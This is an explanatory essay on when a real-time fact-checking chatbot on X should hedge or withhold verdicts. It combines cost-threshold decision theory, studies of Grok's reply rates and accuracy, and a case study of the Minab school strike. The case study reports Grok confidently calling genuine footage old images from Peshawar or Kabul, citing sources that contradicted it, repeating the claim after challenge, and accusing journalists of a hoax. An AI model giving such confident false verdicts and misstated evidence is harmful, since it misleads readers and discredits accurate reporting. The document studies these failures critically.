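# When a real-time fact-checking chatbot should withhold or hedge a public verdict

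## How a public fact-checking reply works, and what errors and hedges cost

Grok is the AI company xAI's chatbot on X (formerly Twitter). Since March 2025, X users have been able to question it publicly by writing "@grok" in a post, and it replies in the same thread. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts that called on the bot in the last week of August 2025. They classed 21.7% of the exchanges they sampled between August and November 2025 as fact-checking, much of it some version of "is this true?"

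The bot can call a claim true or false, say it is unsure, or not address it. Each choice can do harm. A confident answer may be wrong, and an unsure one may leave readers in doubt about something the evidence has already settled. Which harm is worse depends on the claim and on what anyone can know at the time. Statisticians and engineers have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, and a simple version of their solution fits a public chatbot fairly well.

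### From the tag to the posted answer

Suppose a post claims, with a photo, that a road bridge collapsed this morning, and a reader who doubts it writes "@grok is this true?" underneath. The exchange consists of the post, the reader's prompt and the bot's reply. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, reconstructed 169,137 such exchanges from the spring of 2025. About 80% of the prompts were in threads that someone else had started. Half of the requests for verification came within six hours of the post, when a breaking story may have little reporting behind it.

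The software first has to work out what "this" refers to. xAI's *X Search* documentation, last updated in October 2026, describes a function that fetches a post together with the posts above it and the replies below it. Other functions search X by keyword (sorted by "Top" or "Latest"), by meaning, and by user. The model chooses which functions to call and how many times. According to X's help page, Grok also decides whether to search public posts and the web, so a reader who tags the bot has no guarantee that it looked anything up.

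The documentation covers a tool that xAI sells to developers, and the bot on X may run with different settings. In the developer tool, the model does not look at images in the posts it finds unless the developer switches that on, which matters for the bridge. Outsiders cannot easily check how the bot is set up. SpaceXAI, the name xAI now uses on its public code page, publishes the @grok bot's written instructions there but last changed them in November 2025. In July 2025, the software developer Simon Willison complained that xAI updated these files by hand, and he pointed to a line the company had quoted from Grok's instructions that appeared nowhere in the published history.

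After the search, the model writes a short reply from what it retrieved and what it learned in training. It produces the verdict and the wording together, word by word, and xAI doesn't describe a separate step that estimates how likely the claim is to be true. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) measured a median response time of 59 seconds in early 2026. Most of the Grok replies in their data gave readers no specific source to check. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence.

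Mei and colleagues found that Grok replied to about 62% of posts that tagged it. xAI set tighter usage limits for accounts that do not pay, so the other 38% should not be read as caution. Silence is a poor way to express doubt because readers can't tell why a reply is missing.

### What changes when the answer is public

In a private chat, the reader is the person who asked, and she can challenge the answer, ask for its source, or follow up later. On X, the reply also reaches people who never asked, and the asker may not want an answer. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify the requests in their sample, and it coded 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. This group includes users who tag the bot to mock another poster.

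A public fact-checking reply usually has a small audience. Half of the Grok replies that Mei and colleagues tracked had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, and Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44. The mean in Mei and colleagues' sample was 147, about seven times the median, because a minority of replies collected most of the views. The posts at the top of those threads had a median of 39,304 views. One popular post can also draw many separate requests, and the publication Indicator built a public tracker of the posts that draw the most, which it describes in *Who gets Grokked the most*. If a bot makes the same mistake in each of those replies, the mistake reaches many more people than any single reply does.

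View counts also exclude copies of a reply. Mei and colleagues saw users quote earlier Grok posts to win an argument instead of asking again. Users can also share a screenshot, which omits any objections posted later in the thread. A firm "false" is more useful in an argument than a paragraph of qualifications, so confident replies probably spread more widely than hedged ones, although neither study measured that.

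In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 76.8% of users had called on Grok only once, but the true share must be lower because a random sample of posts misses many repeat visits. Mei and colleagues found that 56.9% of Grok's replies had drawn no response after two days. When users did dispute a reply, the researchers saw the bot apologize and change its position in some cases. But a correction seldom reaches bystanders who read the first answer and scrolled on, because it sits further down the thread, under the objection that prompted it, and they have no reason to return. For them, the exchange is a one-shot public reply, meaning that they see only the first answer.

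In the first hours after an event, much of what a chatbot can find by searching X is other posts about the event, often by people who saw the original claim and repeated it. The chatbot also draws on the thread itself, including its jokes and accusations. It can answer a question about the boiling point of ethanol from a long record that nobody wrote in response to the question, but its answer about this morning's bridge may repeat the post that prompted the user to ask.

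### Verdicts, hedges and the two ways of being wrong

The table fixes five terms, each with an invented reply about the bridge.

| Term | Meaning | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The reply tells the reader that a claim is true or false, or that an image is real or fake | "True. The bridge came down at about 7 a.m." |
| Hedge | The reply gives a leaning or a mixed answer and states its uncertainty | "Probably true. Several people nearby posted similar photos, but the road authority has not commented." |
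| Withholding | The reply contains no verdict, or the bot does not reply | "I can't verify this yet. No outlet or official has reported on the bridge." |
| Wrong denial | The reply calls a true claim false, or a real image fake | "False. The photo shows a collapse from 2019." (The bridge did fall this morning.) |
| Wrong affirmation | The reply calls a false claim true, or a fake image real | "True. Local posts confirm the collapse." (The bridge is standing.) |

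Readers cannot tell a wrong denial from a correct one by its wording. A reply such as "False. The photo shows a collapse from 2019" reads the same whether the photo is recycled or current.

Wrongly affirming a post can lead readers to believe something inaccurate, which Wack and Warren call incorrect acceptance. Wrongly denying a post can lead them to doubt something accurate, which they call incorrect rejection. Research on misinformation has concentrated on the first error, but "false" is not a safe default answer for a bot, since people also ask about claims that turn out to be true. Grok's verdicts in early 2026 split almost evenly between "true" and "false".

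Verdicts and hedges are harder to tell apart than they look in the table. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined. Where both coders chose true or false, they agreed 99% of the time. Across all four categories they agreed on only 84%, and nearly all the disagreement was over whether a reply was a verdict or a mixed answer. If two trained coders disagree about that, some ordinary readers will take "probably false, though unconfirmed" as "false", and a hedge that leans the wrong way will then do almost as much harm as the error it was meant to avoid.

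### When a hedge costs less than a verdict

A machine that reads printed characters has a similar choice. It can name the letter or reject the character and pass it to a person. The engineer C. K. Chow, who worked on such machines, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings (Chow 1957) and defined the best machine as the one with the lowest expected cost. His 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections gave the reject option its standard form, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a later machine-learning paper, credits the 1970 paper with the cost-based model.

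Let p be the probability that the claim is true, given everything the bot has found. Let A be the cost of wrongly affirming the claim, B the cost of wrongly denying it, and h the cost of hedging. A correct verdict costs nothing. For now, h also covers withholding a verdict, on the assumption that this costs about as much as hedging.

Saying "true" goes wrong only if the claim is false, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. Saying "false" goes wrong only if the claim is true, so its expected cost is pB. A hedge costs h either way. The bot should choose whichever of the three is cheapest:

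- Say "true" when (1 − p)A is less than h. Rearranged, p must be above 1 − h/A.
- Say "false" when pB is less than h. Rearranged, p must be below h/B.
- Hedge when p lies between these two thresholds.

The values A = 5, B = 10 and h = 1 might suit the bridge, where a wrong denial could send drivers towards a river and a wrong affirmation would mostly send them on a detour. The threshold for "true" is then 1 − 1/5 = 0.80, and the threshold for "false" is 1/10 = 0.10. The bot should hedge when the probability that the claim is true is between these thresholds.

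| p | Expected cost of "true" | Expected cost of "false" | Cost of a hedge | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.75 | 0.50 | 1 | "False" |
| 0.15 | 4.25 | 1.50 | 1 | Hedge |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 1 | Hedge |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 8.50 | 1 | "True" |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 9.50 | 1 | "True" |

The rows for 0.15 and 0.85 show the effect of unequal error costs. A bot that is 85% sure the bridge fell should say so, but one that is 85% sure the bridge is standing should still hedge. For an election-morning hoax that a candidate has quit, one might swap the costs. The bot would then need p above 0.90 to reply "true" but only p below 0.20 to reply "false".

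The rule uses only the ratios h/A and h/B, so no one has to measure the harm from errors and hedges in lives or dollars. Setting h/B at one tenth means judging ten unhelpful hedges to be as bad as one wrong denial. People will and should disagree about that number, but they can at least debate it.

A hedge can also do too much harm to be worth using. The middle band exists only while h/B is smaller than 1 − h/A, which means h must be less than AB/(A + B). In the example, that limit is 50/15, or about 3.3. Above it, the bot should always give a verdict, "true" if p exceeds one third and "false" otherwise. Defenders of prompt, definite answers are in effect claiming that h is high, because readers who get no answer believe the rumor anyway or stop asking. That claim is reasonable for some topics, but it affects only the value of h and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged.

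Under this rule, a larger audience calls for more caution only if it increases the harm from errors by a larger factor than the harm from hedges. If ten times as many people read the reply and every harm grows tenfold, then A = 50, B = 100 and h = 10, and the thresholds stay at 0.80 and 0.10. Suppose instead that errors become twenty times as harmful, because screenshots spread the wrong verdict beyond the thread, while hedges become only ten times as harmful. The bot should then say "true" only above 0.90 and "false" only below 0.05. If hedges become twenty times as harmful and errors only ten, as might happen when thousands of people are waiting to learn whether to evacuate, the thresholds relax to 0.60 and 0.20.

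A large audience justifies more hedging only where it increases the harm from errors faster than the harm from hedges. It justifies a longer search either way, because another minute of searching takes the same computing effort for twenty readers as for two million, and the benefit of a better answer grows with the number of readers.

The single value h combines cases that may differ. An unsure reply may do more harm when the claim is true than when it is false, or the reverse. A hedge and a refusal to judge may also affect readers differently. When the chatbot replies publicly only once, h must also account for readers who would get a firm answer if they came back two hours later but won't return.

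### The probability that the rule needs

All of this assumes that the bot's p is reliable enough to use. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class. A fact-checking bot would then need separate thresholds for "true" and "false", each based on how often that verdict had been wrong.

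A bad probability estimate can lead the system to choose the worse reply even when it follows the rule correctly. In the bridge example, suppose the system reports p = 0.90, but only 70% of the claims it gives that figure turn out to be true. The rule recommends "true" because the expected cost appears to be 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, compared with 1 for a hedge. The real expected cost is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so a hedge would have been better.

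Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, notes that language models' confidence matches their correctness only imperfectly, and that a system forced to choose between true and false can issue a confident verdict on weak or contradictory evidence. Allowing a model to answer "uncertain" does not by itself provide the probability that its verdict is correct. In Yang's system, the model judges whether the evidence is sufficient, without a formula for when to stop. X acknowledges on its help page that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information".

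Early evidence from X makes the problem worse, because copied posts may look much like independent eyewitness posts in a search result. Suppose the odds that the bridge story is true start at even, and each independent eyewitness post doubles them. Five such posts bring the odds to 32 to 1, or p = 0.97, and the bot should say "true". If four of the five people merely copied the first, there is only one witness, so the odds are 2 to 1, or p = 0.67, and the bot should hedge.

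The usual way to check a system's p is to measure its calibration, or how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers collect claims on which the system reported 0.90 and count how often it was right. This works for questions with settled answers, but a bot seldom needs to hedge on those. A good score on them is weak evidence that the system's confidence will be reliable in the first hour after a reported bridge collapse, when the evidence is a few posts and there is no confirmed answer to check the estimate against.

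## How often Grok gives, hedges or withholds a verdict on X

Grok's replies are public, so researchers can count how many contain a verdict, even though nobody outside xAI can see what probability, if any, lies behind each one. Wack and Warren did this for posts that users questioned in January and February 2026. Among the 24,439 posts for which they had an answer, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed answer on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%. Its coverage, the share of claims that receive a verdict, was therefore about 78%.

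Whether 78% is too high depends on how often those verdicts are right and what would have happened if Grok had answered the other 22% firmly. The evidence on both points is weaker than the evidence for the 78% figure, and the main accuracy figures changed between February and September 2026.

### What people ask the bot to do

A minority of the prompts Grok gets on X ask it to check a fact. Bobek and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 to label the purpose of each prompt in their spring 2025 sample. Requests for information, such as "Who is in this picture?", made up 36.6%, and requests for verification 17.8%. Users wanted an opinion or material for a debate in 12.5% of prompts and a joke in 9.9%. Politics came up in 38.0% of exchanges, entertainment in 35.5%, war in 9.5% and health in 8.7% (an exchange could have several topics). Breaking war news, where a wrong verdict may do the most harm,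 is therefore a small share of the exchanges.

Most replies have few readers, but the total number of replies is large. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok or a rival bot from the AI search company Perplexity between February and September 2025. Indicator gave the total as almost 1.4 million in its report on the paper, and the paper's September 2026 version gives 1,555,275. On any of these counts, if the bots answered every request and got one in a hundred wrong, they would have posted well over 10,000 wrong replies. In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues, such replies changed what readers believed.

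Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while Perplexity's users were more likely to be Democrats. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Many of the verdicts therefore become part of political arguments, where people can use wrong answers as well as right ones.

### How Wack and Warren counted

Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of replies on X that tagged Grok and contained "is this true", "is this correct", "fact-check this" or "factcheck this". The sample contained 47,899 queries, which implies nearly half a million in two months, or about 8,000 a day. They kept the queries about posts that had opened a thread and were still online in August 2026, and recovered Grok's answer to 30,390 of them.

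The search phrases can miss questions about photos, because someone who doubts one may well ask "is this real?", which matches none of the phrases. Only 5% of the answered queries concerned the authenticity of an image or video, while 89.8% concerned a stated claim, so the 78% is weak evidence about how Grok handles pictures. About 11.5% of the questioned posts had also disappeared by August. If people are quicker to delete posts that turned out to be false, the remaining posts are more accurate overall than the full set that users questioned.

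It is even harder to measure how often Grok doesn't answer. The data collection recorded no reply for 4,657 of the original queries, but it also failed on thousands of others for unrelated or unclear reasons. Wack and Warren warn that a missing reply does not show that Grok failed to answer. Their percentages apply only to questions with a recovered answer.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, sorted the replies. Its instructions defined "true" as affirming the claim "fully or with minor caveats" and "false" as rejecting it fully or mostly. "Mixed" covered partial and non-committal answers. When Grok had answered several queries about one post, Wack and Warren gave the post the first true or false verdict and ignored any earlier hedge. This rule barely inflated the share of posts with a verdict, which was 77.9%, compared with 77.6% of individual replies.

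The 2.1% in the "declined" category mixes deliberate withholding with failure to address the question, so it doesn't show how often Grok chose to withhold a verdict. Claude was to use the category when Grok declined, deflected, could not verify the claim "or answers something else entirely". A careful "I can't verify this yet" about the collapsed bridge would be counted with a reply about the wrong bridge or an unrelated subject.

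It may also be too low. The two people who checked the coding sorted the same 100 replies as Claude, with these totals:

| Coder | True | False | Mixed | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 44 | 34 | 21 | 1 |
| First person | 48 | 31 | 14 | 7 |
| Second person | 46 | 29 | 19 | 6 |

The two people and Claude each found a verdict in 75 to 79 of the 100 replies, so the estimate of coverage looks sound. The breakdown of the remaining replies looks unreliable, because the people counted six or seven in which Grok declined to give a verdict and Claude counted only one. A sample of 100 replies is also too small to establish how often Grok declines.

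The two people also disagreed with each other far more about mixed answers than about verdicts, as the previous section described, because the instructions don't define how large a caveat must be to make an answer "mixed". Suppose Grok replies, "Yes, the bridge collapsed, though only one lane fell and it happened on Monday." A coder who cares mainly about the collapse will call the errors minor caveats and code the reply "true", while one who thinks the date matters will code it "mixed". The right code depends on what the post was trying to say.

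Grok's response times varied little, with the middle half of replies taking between 45 and 75 seconds, so the bot evidently doesn't wait for more reporting before answering difficult questions. Wack and Warren's figure of 30.4% for replies that name or link a source is based on a loose standard, because naming an outlet or institution was enough to qualify.

Grok sometimes gave opposite verdicts on the same post. Wack and Warren's totals imply that 233 posts received both a "true" and a "false". At most 4,530 posts in the sample had more than one verdict, so Grok contradicted itself on at least 5% of them. Some of these cases may be coding mistakes, since Claude and the human coders disagreed on 3% to 4% of the replies that both had coded as verdicts. In others, Grok may have changed its answer for a good reason, such as new reporting.

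Grok does not strongly favor affirming or denying claims. When each post is counted once, 51.4% of its verdicts were "true". When every reply is counted, the share was 46.9%, because posts that Grok judged false attracted more questions. The "true" share was between 49% and 59% in every topic that Wack and Warren examined, including war, health and politics. In a survey they commissioned, 1,000 American adults guessed how often Grok answers "true", and the median guess was in the 45–54% range.

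### Were the mixed answers too cautious?

A hedge is unnecessary if the evidence has already settled the question. To compare Grok's answers with another system's, Wack and Warren drew 200 replies from each of the true, false and mixed groups, using only requests that Claude had coded as sincere. They then gave the original posts, without Grok's replies, to Sonar, a Perplexity model that searches the web before answering. Sonar judged whether each post's central claim was accurate.

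| Grok's answer | Sonar: accurate | Sonar: inaccurate | Sonar: mixed | Sonar: unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 149 | 28 | 2 | 21 |
| False | 36 | 142 | 0 | 22 |
| Mixed | 100 | 67 | 3 | 30 |

Sonar reached a firm answer on 167 of the 200 posts that had drawn a mixed reply, and it judged 100 of them accurate. The comparison cannot show that Grok should have answered "true" to those 100.

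Sonar answered after Grok and could use any reporting that had appeared since, whereas Grok had about a minute to reply, often to a very new post. If no official had confirmed a bridge collapse by 8 a.m. and the road authority confirmed it at noon, a hedge at 8 was still the right reply. To find a mistaken hedge, researchers would have to reconstruct what a search could have found when Grok replied.

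Sonar also had a narrower question, because its instructions were to judge the central claim and disregard loose wording, rounded figures and missing context. Many misleading posts have an accurate central claim. If a post gives a correct crime figure but implies a trend that doesn't exist, Grok can reasonably call it mixed and Sonar can reasonably call it accurate. Sonar also received only a note that a post had an image, not the image itself, so for some posts it had less information than a human reader would.

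Even if Sonar was right every time, a 60–40 split is roughly what we would hope for among hedged claims. The bridge example in the previous section used penalties of 5 for a wrong affirmation, 10 for a wrong denial and 1 for a hedge. If all Grok knew about these posts was that 60% of them were accurate, the average penalty would be 0.4 × 5 = 2 for answering "true" and 0.6 × 10 = 6 for answering "false". Hedging, with a penalty of 1, is the best option. A better system might have separated the 100 from the 67, but a bot that could not tell them apart was right to hedge.

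Grok's firm verdicts do less well in the same exercise. Sonar agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, excluding posts that Sonar could not resolve or called mixed. If Sonar was right, about 16% of Grok's affirmations and 20% of its denials were wrong. Using the invented bridge figures, the average harm is 0.79 for a "true" verdict, slightly less than for a hedge, and 2.02 for a "false" verdict, twice as much as for a hedge. Without those figures, Grok's denials were worth posting, on average, only if a wrong denial does less than about five times the harm of a hedge. The limit for its affirmations is about six times.

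These averages surely include some easy, safe denials, which Grok could have kept while hedging on the doubtful ones. The difference between 16% and 20% is also small for samples of this size, and Sonar must have made some of the errors itself. Still, most of the harm in this calculation comes from firm replies. Grok's mixed answers look defensible, and it should probably have given more of them in place of some of its verdicts.

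Wack and Warren did not record whether the mixed replies leaned toward true or false. They gave "probably true, but unconfirmed" and "probably false, but unconfirmed" the same code. Some readers will take the leaning as the answer, so a study that recorded it would be more useful than another count of hedged replies.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Checking Grok against another language model is an imperfect test, because two systems that search the same web can make the same mistake. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Renault and colleagues instead compared Grok with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time, and the Perplexity bot's matched 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time, which Renault and colleagues reported was significantly higher than the bots' rates.

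The fifth version, published in September 2026, added two authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. According to Wack and Warren, it covers 188 posts, each rated "false", "uncertain" or "true" by three fact-checkers. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap had shrunk from 9.5 points to 1.4, and more than half of that change came from lower agreement among the fact-checkers. With 188 posts, Grok's figure has a margin of error of roughly seven points, so these data can't establish whether there is a gap. Citations need to specify the version, because the September figures no longer support the claim that Grok does worse than a fact-checker, as the February figures did.

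Both versions describe the bot as it was in 2025, and Grok 3 is an old model. The February version reported that Grok models accessed through xAI's API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. Some of the bot's errors may therefore come from how xAI runs it on X rather than from the model's limits.

Grok agreed with individual fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with one another, at 57.9% compared with 59.3%. This is easier than matching their accuracy. Suppose the three fact-checkers split two against one whenever they disagreed. Every pair agrees on a unanimous post, but only one pair in three agrees on a split post, so an average of 59.3% means that about 39% of the posts were unanimous and 61% were split. A bot that always sided with the majority would match a randomly chosen fact-checker on all of the unanimous posts and two thirds of the split ones, or about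 80% overall. Grok's rate was well below that, so it was far from consistently matching the majority view.

Split posts are awkward for a bot that answers only "true" or "false". On this estimate, more than half of the posts were split, with at least one professional in three choosing a different answer. Some splits must have been between "uncertain" and a verdict, and others between "true" and "false". The published rate doesn't separate the two kinds, but a flat "false" overstates how settled the matter is in both.

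The right response depends on why the experts disagree. If they read the same evidence and one finds it too thin, the bot should hedge. If they disagree about what the post claims, a hedge is a poor solution because more evidence won't settle the disagreement. The bot can instead split the claim and say, "The bridge did close this morning. It closed for planned repairs, not because it collapsed." This gives a firm verdict on each part, whereas a one-word "mixed" wouldn't tell the reader which part is wrong.

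When Grok and Perplexity contradict each other about a claim that is either true or false, one of them is wrong, so their contradictions give a rough minimum for their errors without a human judge. In the February version, the two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false. On the rest, presumably, one gave a verdict and the other was unsure. Among posts on which both gave a verdict, they contradicted each other at least a fifth of the time (13.6 out of no more than 66.2). Wack and Warren's later test with Sonar produced a similar rate, 64 contradictions in 355.

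A bot could check each claim with a second system before posting and hedge whenever the two disagreed. It would then hedge up to a fifth of its verdicts, including some correct ones, and would not catch mistakes that both systems make. Shared mistakes are probably common in the first hour after an event, when both systems may be reading the same copied posts.

### What xAI tells the bot to do

How readily Grok gives a verdict may depend partly on its written instructions. When xAI first published them in May 2025, Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that they described Grok as "extremely skeptical". Two months later, after Grok had posted antisemitic replies, xAI quoted some of the wording it blamed in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Grok was to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", avoid repeating information already in the post, and reflect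 the post's tone.

xAI made another change that month after Grok 4, when users asked its opinion, searched for what Elon Musk or the company had said on the subject. Willison picked out a new line requiring responses to stem from the model's own independent analysis.

These lines from 2025 are about the bot's manner and independence. None sets a length for the reply, requires a named source or gives a standard of evidence for answering "true" or "false". They predate the replies that Wack and Warren collected, and xAI revised the published file again in November 2025. Telling the bot to be engaging probably discourages hedging, since "I can't verify this yet" is dull, but xAI has not reported measuring that effect.

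xAI could fairly easily measure the effect of adding a line about evidence to Grok's instructions. It says it ran "multiple ablations" to find the wording behind the July replies, which means it removed parts of the instructions and checked how the answers changed. It could likewise put the same few thousand questions to Grok with and without the new line, then compare the share of firm verdicts and the share of those that turn out to be wrong.

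## The Minab school strike: a firm denial from thin early evidence

Wack and Warren's averages rest mostly on written claims, so they are a poor guide to how Grok handles war images. One well-documented case began on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran, when at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in the south. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Videos of the ruined building reached X the same day, and users asked Grok what they showed. Grok told some users that the footage was from Peshawar, Pakistan, in 2014 and others that it was from Kabul in 2021. One reply denied that any Iranian school had been struck.

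### What was known on the first day

Human Rights Watch (2026) found a satellite image showing the school intact at 10:23 a.m. and traced the first video of the aftermath to 11:47. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, collected accounts that put the first hit at about 11:16 or 11:20. Posts about the strike began shortly after 11:30. A few hours later, Iran's state broadcaster reported 40 dead, and the Tasnim news agency quoted the local governor's figure of 51.

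Outside confirmation was slow for reasons unrelated to whether the story was true. Internet traffic in Iran fell by 98% that day. Government restrictions kept most foreign journalists out of the country, AP (2026) reported, and the shutdown made it nearly impossible to hear from ordinary people. A week later, Human Rights Watch still could not safely speak to witnesses.

The Spanish public broadcaster RTVE published its first report at 14:36 (17:06 in Minab, if that is Spanish time) and attributed the account to the Iranian government. By then the video had been online for more than five hours.

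One of the posts that users asked Grok to check included the video and stated that joint US-Israeli strikes had killed 51 children. The post made at least three claims, and the evidence for each developed at a different speed.

| Claim | Evidence on 28 February | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The video shows the school in Minab | Several people matched the building to satellite images | Human Rights Watch verified videos and photographs of the aftermath |
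| The strike killed 51 children | Figures from Iranian officials, still rising | State media reached 168 dead by 4 March, a prosecutor cut the total to 156 in April, and Airwars identified 157 people by name |
| The US and Israel were responsible | Iran's accusation | AP attributed the strike to at least one US missile in July, when the US government had still not accepted the blame |

A single "true" or "false" would have been a bad answer to that post on any date in the table.

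### What Grok told users

Chandra (2026) collected Grok's replies in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. When asked when and where the video was filmed, Grok answered that it showed the aftermath of the Taliban attack on the Army Public School in Peshawar on 16 December 2014. When another user asked for proof, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC broadcast whose footage looked nothing like the video. After a user pointed this out, Grok repeated the claim, listed "crowds, damaged building, smoke, debris, silver car" as exact matches, and added, "No US-Israel strike on an Iranian school."

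Grok's answer to other users was Kabul, where an attack on the Sayed ul-Shuhada school killed dozens of girls in May 2021. One of these replies cited the New York Times, the Guardian, Al Jazeera and Wikipedia, according to *Grok e la strage in Iran* (2026), published by the Italian site Open. Open checked the New York Times article and found that its pictures contradicted Grok's answer. Wack and Warren would have counted this reply as one that named a source.

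Grok also gave the right answer to some users. A reply in Spanish placed the picture in Minab, credited the news agency EFE and the Iranian broadcaster IRIB, and called it a "100%" match with "today's" bombing. Chandra dates all three versions to 1 March, while the posts embedded in the article are dated 28 February. Time zones may explain the difference, because 1 March began in India when it was 10 p.m. on 28 February in Iran. If so, Grok was still placing the video in Pakistan more than ten hours after it first appeared.

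The correct reply was overconfident too. EFE's pictures came from the Iranian agencies Tasnim and Mehr, so EFE and IRIB were not independent sources on the strike. Grok had enough evidence to report what Iranian sources were saying, but claiming a "100%" match required comparing the building itself.

### EFE, the accusations and the correction

People quickly used the Kabul replies as evidence against the press. RTVE's *Grok amplifica la desinformación* (2026) traced posts that accused RTVE, EFE, the channel Antena 3 and the newspaper El País of using a false image. Many of these posts cited Grok, which itself called the media reports a hoax. El Colombiano, relaying EFE's account, described supporters of Israel and the United States citing the bot's supposed check to accuse the media.

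EFE's journalists protested that Grok had dismissed a video they had just uploaded. According to Ara's *Iranian citizens protest in Tehran against the bombings* (2026), their statement drew a great deal of abuse. Grok also accused the German public broadcaster ZDF of lying about the bombing, this time telling people who asked in German that the footage came from Peshawar.

Grok kept giving the wrong answer for hours. On 1 March it posted a reply that acknowledged the error and attributed it to visual similarities with the Kabul attack. RTVE compared the two recordings and found no such similarities. Grok's explanation is also weak evidence of what caused the error, since the bot generated it after the fact in the same way as any other reply.

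One wrong reply had more than 145,000 views and 2,000 shares. Two of the corrections that RTVE found had 39 and 116 views, and a third reached 39,000 after users complained about the imbalance. RTVE concluded that X's algorithm had boosted the falsehood and limited the correction, but the view counts don't establish that. An audience of 39 is ordinary for a Grok reply, while 145,000 is unusual. People had a reason to share "Kabul, 2021" because they could use it to win an argument. Few had a similar reason to share the retraction, and that alone could produce the gap without any change to how X ranked posts.

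### How journalists placed the footage

In New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), a journalist recounts checking the video. The journalist ran screenshots from several points in it through Google, Bing and Yandex image search and found no copy from before 28 February. A source had said that the school was on Resalat Boulevard, beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), so the journalist spent about 30 minutes following that road on satellite maps and comparing trees and the building's outline with the video.

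Two other investigators, Chris Osieck and Anno Nemo, arrived at the same coordinates. The three matches weren't fully independent, since the New Lines journalist saw someone else's comparison on Telegram before finishing. But anyone could repeat the check by looking at the same trees, curb and walls. The reporter Nilo Tabrizy posted a set of coordinates on X on 28 February, so at least one precise location was on the platform that day.

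EFE's fact-checkers confirmed the location by comparing a photograph of the ruins with Google's satellite image, as El Ciudadano's *Masacre en escuela de Irán* reported. European broadcasters worked together to locate the site from satellite images, signs in Farsi and eyewitness videos, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*.

These checks involved searching for earlier copies of the video and comparing the building with a map, so they didn't require a witness in Minab or a statement from an army. Searching X for posts is a poor way to do either, and half an hour of map work is a long time for a bot that usually answers in about a minute.

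### The graves

The same error recurred with a photograph of rows of fresh graves dug for the victims. Grok placed it in Jakarta, according to ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, a March 2026 review that the Iranian fact-checking organization Factnameh also published. Grok gave a different explanation in other replies. Google's chatbot Gemini placed the graves in Turkey. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records both errors and notes that researchers confirmed the location from satellite imagery.

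Human Rights Watch used satellite images to date the digging at Minab's Hermud cemetery, about 3.5 kilometers from the school. Workers were preparing the ground on the afternoon of 1 March, and rows of individual graves were visible by 4 March. The organization could not confirm that all of the roughly 100 graves were for people killed at the school, so a careful reply would have stated the place firmly but hedged the number.

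Grok and Gemini both denied that the graves were in Minab but disagreed about where they were. Checking with a second system and hedging on any disagreement would have worked here only if the bot compared the explanations. A bot that compared only verdicts of "real" or "fake" would have counted a second wrong answer as confirmation.

### When a failed search counts against a claim

Nobody outside xAI can see what Grok retrieved or how it used the results. The wording of its replies suggests that it found no independent confirmation of the strike, but did find an older attack on a school that had left similar rubble, smoke and crowds. It then seems to have treated the missing confirmation as a sign that the report was false and the older attack as the explanation for the video.

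The wording of users' questions may have contributed to Grok's wrong answers. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question. Two of the Kabul replies begin with "yes", which suggests that the users had already proposed Kabul. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the correct Spanish reply begins with "no", and the user who received the Peshawar answer seems to have asked an open question.

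It is sometimes sound to infer that a claim is false because nobody has confirmed it. On 24 February, four days before the strike on Minab, an X user posted a video of a supposed explosion in the Nasir Bagh area of Peshawar. Soch Fact Check searched for credible reports and found none, which raised its suspicions. A large explosion in a big city with working phones and a local press would normally produce reports quickly. Soch Fact Check then searched for frames from the video and found a copy from July 2021, probably filmed at a port in Dubai.

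The difference between Nasir Bagh and Minab is how likely a search was to fail if the event had really happened. Bayes' rule puts this in a line:

odds after the search = odds before × (chance of finding nothing if the claim is true ÷ chance of finding nothing if it is false)

Suppose, using invented percentages, that a search finds no confirmation for 99% of false claims. If the Peshawar explosion had been real, the chance of finding nothing might have been 5%, so a failed search would cut even odds that it was real to about 1 to 20, or p = 0.05. For Minab on the first afternoon, with the internet down and reporters shut out, the chance of finding no independent confirmation of a real strike might have been 90%. A failed search would then lower p only from 0.50 to 0.48. The 5% and 90% figures would have to be much closer before the two searches deserved similar weight.

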